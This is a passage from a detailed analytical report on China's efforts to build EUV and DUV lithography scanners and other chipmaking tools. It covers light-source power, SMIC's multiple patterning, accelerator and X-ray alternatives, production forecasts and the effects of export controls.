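Even so, three to five years could be right for the source alone. ASML raised its source's power from one watt in 2010 to 250 in 2018, doubling it about once a year. At that rate Langdao would need about four years to get from 15 watts to 250, or nearly six if it is really starting from 4.5. Langdao can learn from what ASML has published, but it has less money than ASML and has never run a source in a fab.

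Langdao's speed so far is also less surprising than its founding date suggests, because its founder's team built on work from a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University. 钛媒体 argues that the company moved quickly because it could buy vacuum systems, pumps and mirrors from Chinese suppliers that had spent years developing them.

The first customers for a source of this size may be outside lithography. In 2012 the American company Energetiq was already selling an EUV source for inspecting masks, which produced 20 watts measured over half of all the directions in which the plasma shines (*EUV Light Source* (2012)). Ahn told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that Esol, a South Korean company that develops sources for inspection, could also announce that it had made an EUV source and printed a pattern, but that this would mean little for commercial chip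 production.

### Other ways to make the light

Other Chinese teams are trying different designs. Lin's team replaced ASML's carbon dioxide laser with a solid-state one, which is more compact and energy-efficient. China already has a large industry making such lasers, so this design also avoids TRUMPF's technology and some related patents.

*1 μm 激光激发固体 Sn 靶等离子体 EUV 辐射特性实验研究* (胡, 何 and colleagues, 2025) reports as its main result that the team's laser turned 3.42% of its energy into usable EUV light. Asia Times puts the figure at 3.2% for a 2019 experiment at ARCNL, a Dutch research centre that works with ASML, and gives 5.5% as the commercial standard. The target in the paper was solid tin, although Asia Times says the laser hit tin droplets. Using a solid target makes the experiment much easier, because a production source has to supply and hit a fresh droplet 50,000 times a second.

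The Harbin team uses a laser to vaporise tin, then sends a high-voltage current through the vapour to heat it into a plasma. Chinese media report a power of about 100 watts, far more than Langdao's figure. If all of that power entered a scanner, the formula would give about 112 wafers an hour under the more favourable assumptions, but it isn't clear where the team measured the power. Some analysts doubt that the underlying physics will let the design reach much higher power. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* says this kind of source can be simpler and cheaper for inspection, but that its cost rises sharply for lithography.

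Two other designs look even less suitable for making chips. The Chinese company Lumiverse has a small light source that produces about one microwatt, according to an article reposted on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum. A commercial scanner needs at least 200 million times as much. Some reports have proposed using a synchrotron, a large ring-shaped particle accelerator that emits light as it bends a beam of electrons. TechInsights considers synchrotrons useful for research but impractical for manufacturing.

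### When China might have a production machine

Forecasts range from 2028 to some time after 2036, but they do not all refer to the same milestone.

| Who | When they said it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive | April 2025 | China needs "many, many years" to develop EUV technology |
| Chinese government | reported in December 2025 | working chips from the prototype by 2028 |
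| People close to the Shenzhen project | December 2025 | working chips by 2030 |
| Jeff Koch, SemiAnalysis | December 2025 | feasible, no date |
| Langdao's staff | October 2026 | mass production of the light source in 2029 to 2031 |
| South Korean specialists | October 2026 | a viable machine is doubtful before 2036 |

The insiders know the Shenzhen machine best, and their date is two years later than the official one, presumably because they expect the optics to take longer to fix than the government hopes. Either date would be earlier than outside analysts expected before the prototype became public, when they thought China would need a decade to match the West on chips.

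The prototype was already finished but still secret when Fouquet made the remark. ASML's own slow progress supports his view, though the company also has an interest in seeming hard to copy. His phrase "many, many years" is vague enough to fit almost any of the other forecasts.

Koch, a former ASML engineer, has no doubt that China can eventually build an EUV machine, because it can copy a technology that already works. Koch would see meaningful progress in a light source that has enough power, is reliable and doesn't produce too much contamination. Langdao's figures fall short on power, and 100 hours of running is too short to test reliability and contamination.

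The South Korean specialists are the most sceptical. Jo reports that they doubt China can develop a viable machine in the next decade, because Langdao's source falls far short of commercial requirements and because they see other motives for publicising it. Ahn thinks China may want to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, points out that state-backed projects have to show results and that prototypes attract funding.

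Ahn also recalls that China announced an older type of scanner a few years ago and says it has yet to be heard of in mass production. That precedent is weaker now. The announcement was premature, but China began limited production of immersion DUV scanners in 2026, according to Li (2026) in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*.

The insiders and the Korean specialists could both be right, because a first working chip comes years before production in economic volume. ASML's machines printed their first test chips in 2008, and ASML shipped its first production machine in 2013. The first products with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019, 11 years after the test chips and six years after the production machine. If China makes its first working chip between 2028 and 2030 and then needs six to 11 years, it would reach commercial production between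 2034 and 2041.

This is a rough estimate. The six-year case is optimistic because it assumes the machine that prints China's first chip will be as complete as ASML's 2013 production model. But a lack of money and demand caused some of ASML's delay, and China has plenty of both. A government that only wants a few thousand wafers a month for its most important chips could also start production with machines that no commercial fab would accept. That could bring production forward to the early 2030s, but China would still be far from replacing ASML.

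### What was quick to copy and what was not

The project quickly copied the basic layout and obtained the parts it could buy or salvage. Low-power light sources also came quickly, and several teams now have one. Progress has been slowest on the imaging mirrors, which nobody in China can buy and which take rare skill to make. The light sources also still lack high power and long running times. Teams achieve those mostly by building a source, running it until something fails and improving it.

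The Shenzhen team had former ASML staff and a finished design to copy, but it did not build its prototype especially quickly. China's drive to recruit chip experts began in 2019, and the machine was ready about six years later, in early 2025. ASML took about five years to build its own first machines, from 2001 to 2006, with help from Zeiss and American research. The comparison is loose, partly because outsiders don't know when the Shenzhen work itself began. But it gives little reason to think that having a working design to copy makes hardware development much faster.

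The recruits were probably essential. The people who spoke to Reuters said reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans' intimate knowledge of the technology. Langdao is a partial exception, since public accounts trace its light source to Tsinghua rather than ASML. This fits the idea that a university group can build a weak source from published science, but a complete machine takes people who have worked on one. Because the Shenzhen project relied on ASML's former staff, a country that could not hire them would probably be slower.

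None of these accounts documents a role for AI in the work. The closest thing is Langdao's own plasma simulation software, which it uses to develop its source, but 钛媒体 does not describe the software as AI. Engineers on a secret project may well use AI models for calculations, coding or reading patents without anyone reporting it. But the prototype dates from early 2025, when AI was much weaker than it is now, so the years it took are a reasonable measure of how long such copying takes without much AI help.

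## Making advanced chips without ASML's EUV machines

A country that can neither buy nor copy an EUV machine may still be able to print advanced chips some other way. China already does so with older DUV scanners. The US start-up xLight is building a particle accelerator to supply EUV light, and another, Substrate, wants to replace EUV with X-rays.

### Printing finer lines than the scanner can

Chip engineers measure how tightly lines are packed by their pitch, the distance from the middle of one line to the middle of the next. The best immersion DUV scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, and the factor k₁ cannot go below 0.25 for repeated lines. The smallest possible pitch in one exposure is therefore 2 × 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 72 nanometres, though in practice fabs stay closer to 80. The finest wires in the newest process at SMIC,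 China's largest foundry, have a pitch of 32.5 nanometres.

The simplest way past the limit is to split the pattern between two masks. The fab prints and etches every other line, then prints and etches the rest. If the second mask is slightly out of position, half the lines will be too. If each mask is typically off by 1.5 nanometres and the errors are independent, the gap between neighbouring lines is typically off by about 2.1 nanometres.

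For the densest layers, fabs use self-aligned patterning, in which no mask has to line up with an earlier one, as SemiWiki explains. The scanner prints temporary lines, for example 20 nanometres wide at a pitch of 80. A deposition tool coats them with a 20-nanometre film, and an etching tool removes the film everywhere except on the sides of each line. The fab then dissolves the temporary lines, leaving two thin walls of film for each line, at a pitch of 40. The fab can repeat the process with the walls as the new temporary lines, which produces four lines from each original one and takes one lithography step and two film depositions, according to Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning*.

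The error now comes from the film. If it is 22 nanometres thick instead of 20, the gap where the temporary line stood is still 20 nanometres, but the gap on the other side of each wall shrinks to 16. This error, called pitch walking, gets worse with each doubling, according to The Chip Collective's *How To Write Small and Do Other Things Small Part 2*. The walls are also long stripes, which the fab has to cut into separate wires. *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* (Patel, Koch and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cutting needs its own precisely aligned mask, so the alignment problem returns.

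All this adds steps. Semiconductor Engineering's *New Patterning Options Emerging* reported 40 to 50 masking layers for a 28-nanometre chip and projected 80 to 85 at 7 nanometres. If each extra layer ruined one chip in 200, adding 35 layers would ruin 16% of the output.

It is less clear whether multiple patterning costs more than EUV. According to a SemiWiki article, two DUV exposures are much cheaper than one EUV exposure and use half the energy. But the tightest layers need more than two exposures, and each additional one takes up time on a scanner that China may not be able to replace.

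### How far SMIC has got

SMIC's newest process, N+3, is the third generation of its 7-nanometre technology, and Huawei uses it for the Kirin 9030 phone chip. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut up one of these chips and used the spacing of the features in each layer to work out how SMIC had printed it.

| Part of the chip | Pitch in nanometres | Likely method |
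|---|---|---|
| Fins (the raised channels of the transistors) | about 32 | four lines from one |
| Lowest wiring layer | 32.5 | four lines from one |
| Second wiring layer | 38 | two lines from one |
| Third wiring layer | 40 | two lines from one |
| Fifth to seventh wiring layers | 80 to 82 | single exposure |

SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, which uses EUV for some layers. SMIC reached this density partly through design choices, such as giving each transistor only two fins and placing electrical contacts directly above the gates. But N6 is several generations old, and TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found N+3 significantly less miniaturised than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. Huawei's phone chip is also inefficient. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt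 than Huawei's fastest core does on 4.5 watts. Ahmad and Wagner attribute that gap to both Huawei's core designs and SMIC's process.

SMIC still has some room to increase transistor density without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that its next process generation could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the level of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, but would probably need quadruple patterning on more wiring layers. The generation after that could reach 164 million by moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

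The yield estimates look contradictory at first. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that four out of five of the AI chips SMIC makes for Cambricon, a Chinese design firm, miss their targets. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* relays a bank's forecast of 30% for Huawei's AI chips at the end of 2025, taken from a snippet on social media. Epoch AI, meanwhile, assumes 70% for a Huawei phone chip in a worked example. Most of the difference may just be size, because a bigger chip is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model,

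yield = e^(−defects per area × chip area)

A yield of 70% on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, 18% of dies the size of those in Huawei's 2025 AI processor (665 square millimetres) would work, compared with 35% of dies of 400 square millimetres. Huawei moved to dies of about 400 square millimetres for its 2026 processor, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason.

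Yields may be getting worse as SMIC does more quadruple patterning, according to Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026). TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026) reports that the company's gross margin fell to 19.2% at the end of 2025 from 22.6% a year earlier. One Chinese outlet blamed poor 7-nanometre yields, while SMIC blamed depreciation. SMIC's explanation is at least plausible, since it spent $8.1 billion on capital investment in 2025, or 87% of its revenue. The lower margin therefore doesn't establish that yields have worsened.

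China is expanding its advanced chip production anyway. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) gives a goal of 100,000 advanced wafers, presumably per month, within one to two years, up from under 20,000. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's advanced capacity alone at 45,000 a month by the end of 2025, so outside estimates of the starting point differ by more than a factor of two. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is also licensing its two newest processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, on government orders. All of these fabs need immersion DUV scanners, which China has only begun to make itself.

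Huawei is trying to get around the density limit by stacking one layer of logic on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The first phone with such a chip, the Mate 90 Pro Max, came out on 1 October 2026 (Chu, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*). Huawei claims 54% more transistors per square millimetre and 41% less power. The density figure divides the transistors in both layers by the area of one, and other companies can stack layers too. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that, by Huawei's method, an AMD processor due in 2026 would reach 460 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 295 million for Huawei's planned 2031 chip.

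Stacking is also much harder with large chips. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of all stacked pairs will work. At the same defect rate, only one or two in a hundred pairs of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, unless Huawei removed the bad dies before bonding. Huawei's AI processors are not due to use LogicFolding until 2030.

### Light from a particle accelerator

xLight's machine is a free-electron laser. An accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them through a row of magnets with alternating poles, which make them weave from side to side and give off light. The light pushes the electrons into thin bunches that radiate in step, and this makes the beam far brighter. The wavelength follows from

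wavelength = magnet period × (1 + K²/2) / (2γ²)

where K measures the strength of the magnets and γ is the electrons' total energy divided by their energy at rest. With a magnet period of 3 centimetres and a K of 1, electrons of about 660 million electronvolts produce light of 13.5 nanometres. Raising their energy by 41% would halve the wavelength, so this kind of source could also supply whatever comes after EUV.

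The laser would stand outside the fab and feed up to 20 scanners, according to Patel and colleagues. Supplying all 20 with 600 watts each, the output of ASML's current source, would take 12 kilowatts of EUV light before transmission losses. xLight promises a tenfold improvement over today's technology. In June 2026 the US government signed a final award of $150 million for a prototype in Albany, New York, according to its standards institute, NIST (2026). Under an earlier NIST letter of intent, the Commerce Department was to receive $150 million in equity. xLight expects to start using the prototype in 2028. As of October 2025, xLight had not yet exposed a wafer, according to Patel and colleagues.

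An accelerator replaces the tin droplets, the laser that hits them and the collector mirror that the tin dirties. The scanner still needs the imaging mirrors, mask, photoresist, stages and vacuum. xLight intends its light source for ASML's scanners and would sell it through ASML, so its success would improve ASML's machines but would not make anyone independent of them.

China would gain more from the technology, because an accelerator might supply the power and running time that its own light sources lack. But an accelerator would not fix the imaging mirrors, which are the Shenzhen prototype's main weakness. A stronger source would also heat the mirrors more, which Patel and colleagues list as one of its limits. They write that several Chinese teams are working on free-electron lasers and other accelerator sources, but they don't name the teams or give dates.

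### X-rays instead of EUV

Substrate is trying to replace the whole scanner. It uses a particle accelerator to produce X-rays with a shorter wavelength than EUV, and it wants to run the machines in its own American fabs instead of selling them. Researchers at MIT made working devices with X-ray lithography in 1972, and IBM built chips with it in the 1990s, but the industry stayed with longer-wavelength tools because they kept improving.

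Substrate has raised $100 million at a valuation of about $1 billion (Hutcheson, 2025, *Substrate X-Ray Lithography*). One investor is In-Q-Tel, which funds technology for national security. The US government itself had not put in money when Substrate announced its plans in October 2025, according to Particle.news' *Substrate Touts X-Ray Lithography Breakthrough After $100 Million Raise*.

Substrate has shown a set of images, which Reuters could not verify. They include lines 12 nanometres wide, printed in one exposure, with gaps of 13 nanometres between their ends. The spaces between the lines are 24 nanometres wide, so the pitch is 36 nanometres. That is looser than the 32.5 nanometres SMIC gets from DUV, and well above the 20 to 22 nanometres that Patel and colleagues give as the target for the coming generations, though Substrate may not have been aiming for the tightest pitch. Substrate's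 advantage over SMIC's method is that one exposure can print complicated patterns as well as parallel stripes.

The other figures are Substrate's own claims. It says it can place one layer on another to within 1.6 nanometres, which is worse than the 0.9 nanometres of ASML's latest EUV machines. It also says line width varies across a wafer by 0.25 nanometres, against 0.7 for ASML, but fabs cannnormally measure variation as small as 0.25 nanometres. Substrate says it will halve the cost of an advanced wafer, but Patel and colleagues found a saving of only 25% in their own model, even with the most favourable assumptions. They still think the machine is real, because their outside contacts say so. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has worked with Substrate since 2022, although they say the staff who did the technical analysis had no access to confidential information.

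Others are much more doubtful. Tom's Hardware's *Substrate's claims about revolutionary ASML-beating chipmaking technology scrutinized* describes a report by the analysts FCR, who complained that Substrate gave no concrete numbers and that photographs of its laboratory show none of the usual lithography equipment. The first complaint is overstated, since Substrate has given the figures above, but nobody outside the company has confirmed those figures. Hutcheson, a veteran analyst at TechInsights, points out that Substrate has developed part of one of the thousands of steps in making a chip.

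Shorter wavelengths also bring physical problems. At 6.5 nanometres, each photon carries about twice the energy of an EUV photon, so the same dose contains about half as many photons. The random variation in how many hit a given spot, relative to the average, grows by about 40%, and a spot that gets too few may not print. X-rays can also pass through the photoresist and damage the transistors underneath.

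Substrate aims to have customers' designs ready for manufacture as early as 2028. Patel and colleagues think the best case is volume production at the end of the decade. Hutcheson agrees that 2030 is the next opening for a new lithography tool, but says early production machines would have had to ship in late 2025 to meet it. No independent test of Substrate's machine seems to have appeared in 2026.

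### Would AI favour a new route over a copy?

AI could narrow the gap between the time needed to invent a machine and the time needed to copy one, because invention involves more design work. Suppose, for illustration, that building and testing take ten years in either case, while design takes two years for a copy and six for a new machine. The copy would be ready four years sooner. If AI cut design time by three quarters, the copy would take 10.5 years and the new machine 11.5, reducing the copy's lead to one year.

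For the new machine to be ready sooner than a copy of ASML's, it would also have to need less building and testing. That could happen if it avoided the part that takes longest. Substrate's machine would do this if it really works without mirrors as demanding as Zeiss's, but Substrate keeps its optics secret, so outsiders can't tell. Otherwise a new design probably needs more testing than a copy, because nobody knows in advance which parts will fail. The Shenzhen team could take ASML's parts apart and ask people who had worked on them. An AI system designing an X-ray scanner would have decades of published research but no production machine to check its ideas against.

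How fast AI could help also depends on how well engineers can simulate the machine. The equations for electrons in a free-electron laser are well known, so AI could test many designs in simulation before anyone builds one. But engineers need experiments to learn how photoresist behaves under X-rays or how long an optic survives.

AI could help soonest with multiple patterning, because the machines already exist and running fabs produce new data every day. Much of the remaining work is choosing layouts, mask corrections and film thicknesses. Raising the yield of a 400-square-millimetre die from 35% to 60% would give China 1.7 times as many working AI dies from the same scanners. Higher yield would not make the transistors smaller, though, and SMIC's planned improvements already use most of what DUV can do. To go much further, a country would still need EUV mirrors or a working X-ray lithography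 machine.

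## China's older lithography scanners and other chipmaking tools

Multiple patterning lets SMIC make advanced chips without EUV, but it requires immersion DUV scanners, which SMIC buys mostly from ASML. China has been trying to make its own DUV scanners since 2002. Over the same period it has developed most of the other machines in a chip factory, some with much more success. Together, these efforts are the broadest record of what a country can and can't replicate under export controls.

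### Two decades of work on a DUV scanner

SMEE, the state-backed scanner maker, started in 2002 with a contract to build a dry scanner for 193-nanometre light (dry means there is air instead of water between the lens and the wafer). The effort fell well short, and the government had to renew it in 2008 under a second national programme, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (AI Futures Project, June 2026). SMEE had a prototype for 90-nanometre chips by 2011 but has hardly sold any. A simpler model brought in about $50 million in the early 2010s, until SMEE dropped it for lack of interest.

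SMEE's next target was an immersion scanner for 28-nanometre chips, about the most advanced generation that a fab can print with one exposure per layer. The company originally planned to finish it in late 2022, according to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026). Shilov's *China's First 28nm Lithography Tool to Be Delivered This Year* reported in 2023 that it was on track to appear by December. That month an SMEE shareholder announced online that the machine existed, but the post soon disappeared. At a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025, the reporter for TechNode's *Semicon China 2025 the rise of SiCarrier* (2025) looked for the 28-nanometre scanner and found only a mention of a 90-nanometre one, in a dark corner at the back of SMEE's stand.

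Yuliangsheng, a company started in 2022 that belongs to a group of toolmakers linked to Huawei, was ahead of SMEE and had an immersion scanner on test at SMIC by September 2025. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, has since taken in Yuliangsheng's engineers and some of SMEE's. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported that production had begun, and Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified Aishengna as the maker. The plan is to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, which is a small number to call "mass production".

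Aishengna had delivered the first five scanners by the end of July, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). Chinese fabs are testing them, and as of early December there seem to be no reports of a fab using one to make chips for sale.

SMIC aims to use the scanner on its production lines in 2027. If it succeeds, that will be 25 years after SMEE's first contract, 19 after the government restarted the programme and five after Yuliangsheng began. The five-year figure is the least informative, because Yuliangsheng reportedly staffed itself with former Huawei engineers and so did not start from nothing. ASML shipped its first dry 193-nanometre scanner in 1998 and its first immersion scanner six years later, in 2004. China took about 14 years to get from a dry prototype to a fab test of an immersion scanner, although ASML had already shown that it could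 be done.

### How the Chinese scanner compares with ASML's

Nobody has published the Chinese machine's speed or overlay (how closely it aligns one layer with another). James gives a speed of 330 wafers an hour and an overlay of 2.5 nanometres for ASML's current immersion scanners. The Financial Times compared the Chinese design to the NXT:1950i, which ASML introduced in 2008 or 2009. That would put the Chinese design about 17 years behind ASML.

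The best published figure for Chinese overlay is 15 nanometres, from a different machine that can print 110-nanometre features. SMEE won a government contract worth about $16 million for that scanner in December 2025. If a fab used a scanner with that overlay to print 20-nanometre lines with 20-nanometre gaps, an error of the full 15 nanometres would put three quarters of each line where the gap should be. Aishengna's scanner must be far more accurate than that to make 28-nanometre chips, but the contract is a useful guide to what SMEE could promise a paying customer.

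Production volume is also a problem. ASML ships about 130 immersion scanners a year. China already has 343, including 270 from ASML that can make 7-nanometre chips, according to *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026). Even if Aishengna's machines were as good as ASML's, it would need more than 13 years to build 270 of them at 20 a year. JP Morgan analysts quoted by Potkin also doubt that a handful of scanners is much evidence about high-volume manufacturing, which depends on yield and on reliability over thousands of wafer runs.

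The supply of parts currently limits output. James reports that many critical components come from Japan and that delays there have held 2026 production to about five machines. This is hard to reconcile with SMEE's claim, reported in DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026), that more than 90% of the key components in its scanners for wafer production are domestic. SMEE may be counting simpler scanners than Aishengna's, and even a scanner with 90% domestic components can't run without the imported ones.

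The laser is one of the uncertain parts. American Affairs mentions reports that the scanner being tested at SMIC has a Chinese laser. But Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* describes the 193-nanometre prototype from Beijing RSLaser, a leading Chinese supplier, as suitable only for 90- and 65-nanometre machines.

AI Futures Project expects Chinese scanners capable of 7-nanometre production to enter large-scale commercial use around 2035. It treats the 2025 prototype as equal to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took eight more years to ship the scanner that China now uses for 7-nanometre chips, and TSMC started selling such chips three years after that. Adding the same intervals to 2025 gives 2033 for the scanner and 2036 for chip sales. A cruder calculation, based on the 27 to 30 years the whole industry took, gives 2032 to 2038.

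These dates may be somewhat late. ASML had no reason to hurry in 2007, because chipmakers were still several generations away from needing 7-nanometre production, whereas SMIC already makes such chips and knows what it needs from a scanner. But ASML could rely on Zeiss for lenses, while China can't be sure of its supply of foreign parts. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis is more optimistic and predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV tools by 2030. A group of Chinese academics and chip executives has proposed a more modest goal for the five-year plan ending in 2030: secure production at 28 nanometres, stable production at 14, and a trial 7-nanometre line using only domestic equipment.

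### Where China advanced faster

Chinese toolmakers supplied 8% of the country's chipmaking equipment in 2021 and 23.2% in 2025, according to Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (2026), which forecasts 39% for 2030. The share varies widely between tools. The table gives three measures: localization rates from Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* (2026), figures from China's semiconductor industry association, and world market shares from Dohmen and Feldgoise's *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), which updates CSET's data.

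| Tool | Domestic share in China, 2025 (Yole Group) | Domestic share in China, 2025 to early 2026 (industry association) | Chinese share of world market, 2025 (CSET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | over 30% | – | 12.6% |
| Etching and cleaning | over 30% | over 40% (etching) | 10.2% |
| Deposition | over 30% | over 40% | 9.8% |
| Metrology and inspection | about 12% | about 25% | – |
| Ion implantation | about 12% | under 25% | – |
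| Lithography | under 5% | 18% | 0.2% |

The first and last columns agree well. China buys about 37% of the world's chipmaking equipment, so toolmakers with 30% of the Chinese market and no exports would have 11% of the world market. By the same arithmetic, 0.2% of the world lithography market is about 0.5% of China's. The association's 18% must therefore measure something else, and James notes that most of it is for older chips and packaging, where the machines are much less demanding.

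Counting tools instead of money also raises the domestic share. 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, gives a share of 23% by the value of the year's purchases and 35% by installed equipment. If both figures cover the same year's tools, and the second is a simple count, the average Chinese tool costs a little over half as much as the average foreign one. This is probably partly because Chinese tools are priced lower than similar foreign ones, and partly because China still imports the most expensive kinds.

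Chinese toolmakers have gained domestic market share fastest in etching. The research firm MIR estimates that their share of China's etching tool market rose from 10% in 2021 to 37% in 2025, while their share in cleaning tools rose only from 23% to 30% (reported in 芯智讯, 2026, *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”*). Naura, which makes etching, deposition and cleaning tools, was the world's fifth-largest chip equipment company by sales in 2025. Piotech, a deposition specialist, had about 13 times as much revenue in 2025 as in 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers booked record 2025 revenues*.

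Even in the categories where China has succeeded, it has gaps in the most advanced tools. Atomic layer deposition, which advanced chips depend on, builds a film one layer of atoms at a time. China had less than 1% of the world market for these tools in 2024, compared with 7% for deposition tools as a whole (CSET). YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, wants 70% of its tools to be domestic but still needs foreign ones for its advanced products (Li 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*).

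China's position in ion implantation may be starting to improve. China lost market share over the five years to 2024, then gained 2.8 percentage points in 2025, its largest gain in any category. One year is limited evidence, but it suggests that a weak category can improve quickly once a Chinese supplier has a tool that fabs will accept.

### Why scanners are harder than etching tools

Part of the difference comes from tolerances. An etching tool works on the whole wafer at once and cuts wherever the scanner has left an opening. It has to control depth and shape very precisely, but the scanner has already set each feature's position. A scanner has to place every pattern to within a few nanometres, hundreds of times an hour. Measuring tools have to be more accurate still. A common rule is that a gauge's error should be no more than a tenth of the error it checks, so a tool that checks an overlay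 error of 2.5 nanometres should be accurate to about 0.25 nanometres.

Scanner parts are also harder to obtain. An etching tool needs pumps, valves, power supplies and a chamber that withstands corrosive gas, and several firms make most of these, but very few companies in the world can make a scanner's lens or laser. Shortages also affect the tools that are easier to make, though less severely. *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that slow component deliveries could hold up Chinese toolmakers' record orders.

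The third difference is access to customers. A fab can try a new etching tool on an undemanding step and keep its foreign tools for the rest. YMTC had little choice but to use Chinese tools after 2022, when the United States blocked it from getting American equipment or having its existing American machines serviced. Naura and AMEC, another etching specialist, took over much of that work. American Affairs argues that this experience moved both companies from copying foreign tools to improving their own. By the end of 2024, AMEC had more than 5,000 etching chambers in use.

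China's scanner makers had no such opportunity, because fabs could still get ASML's machines. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that academics, not industrial engineers, had verified the domestic scanners, and that no chipmaker had dared to run one.

### Did export controls slow China or speed it up?

The best evidence that export controls slowed China is the gap between SMIC's chips and TSMC's. TSMC started 7-nanometre production in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre chips. SMIC, which has no EUV scanners, still makes its most advanced chips with improved versions of its 7-nanometre process, and it can't add much advanced capacity without more immersion scanners.

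CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* also reports that China's chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022. This is weaker evidence because the main American controls came in October, too late to explain most of the year's decline.

Despite that, CSIS concludes that the controls mainly sped up the switch to Chinese tools. Before the controls, Chinese toolmakers had only 10 to 15% of their home market, although the state had supported the industry heavily since 2014. Their share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Much of that growth seems to have been in tools for older chips, so it is weaker evidence about advanced production.

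The timing supports this view. Piotech gained nearly all of its world market share in 2023 and 2024, and China's jump in polishing tools also came in 2023. The three largest Japanese makers of wafer-processing tools in Nikkei's survey sold 20% less in China in the year to March 2026, even though China spent about as much on equipment in 2025 as in 2024.

State pressure explains some of the rise. The government now unofficially expects chipmakers to buy at least half of the tools for new capacity from domestic suppliers. But that guidance dates from late 2025, after most of the growth. American Affairs argues that Chinese fabs probably would not have accepted inferior domestic tools so quickly without the export controls. It also argues that relaxing the controls is the only way left for the United States to hold back China's toolmakers. That is probably too strong, since a fab that has lost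 its foreign suppliers once is unlikely to depend on them fully again.

Both sides can be right, because the controls held back China's output of advanced chips and also gave its toolmakers customers. Lithography doesn't settle the argument, because the restrictions on DUV scanners had large gaps. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that Chinese chipmakers were aggressively buying advanced DUV scanners that only certain named companies were barred from buying. China's scanner makers therefore had no protected market, and until recently they had no machine good enough to benefit from one.

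A stricter ban would be a better test. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would stop sales and servicing of immersion scanners in China, but it had not become law by August 2026. It would force Chinese fabs to help Aishengna improve its machines and leave the fabs with less capacity while they did so.

### CSET's five accelerants

In 2021 CSET named five things that would determine how fast China could catch up in chipmaking tools: components, subsidies, written knowledge, tacit know-how, and collaboration between toolmakers and fabs. Five years later, we can judge how much each has mattered.

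China's chip industry has had plenty of subsidies. CSET expected more funding than the industry could use efficiently, and it seems to have been right. The third phase of the state's main chip fund has about $47 billion but was slow to pay it out after earlier corruption scandals. Dozens of firms now make tools with no major differences between them, according to an industry official quoted in Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026). After two decades of state backing, SMEE still has no widely used DUV scanner.

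Written knowledge has not been enough either. China has hacked ASML and related institutions several times, according to AI Futures Project, and it has hundreds of imported DUV scanners that engineers could study or take apart. If China had mainly lacked documents and examples, SMEE should have done much better.

Components still limit production. Aishengna's scanner, for example, contains Japanese parts. CSET recommended that the United States and its allies restrict exports of such parts as well as whole machines. The shortage in 2026 suggests that restricting parts would work for a while, but it would also give Chinese parts makers the same protected market that helped Naura and AMEC.

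Tacit know-how is harder to measure. CSET counted about 1,100 Chinese nationals working for toolmakers abroad and found that few returned to China. In its 2021 survey, seven industry experts rated skilled people about as important as investment, blueprints and machines to inspect combined. TechNode suggests that Naura, AMEC and SiCarrier (Yuliangsheng's parent company) could afford to hire such people from abroad, while SMEE may have struggled to. That fits the order in which the companies succeeded and the EUV prototype's reliance on former ASML staff.

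Collaboration with fabs has changed the most since 2021, when CSET found that Chinese toolmakers struggled to find willing buyers. It also most closely matches the differences in progress between tools. Etching and deposition tools got into working fabs early and improved quickly, while the immersion scanner reached SMIC only in 2025. The cause partly runs the other way, because fabs are more willing to test tools that already work fairly well. But Chinese toolmakers' growth after foreign suppliers withdrew suggests that access to fabs itself made a difference.

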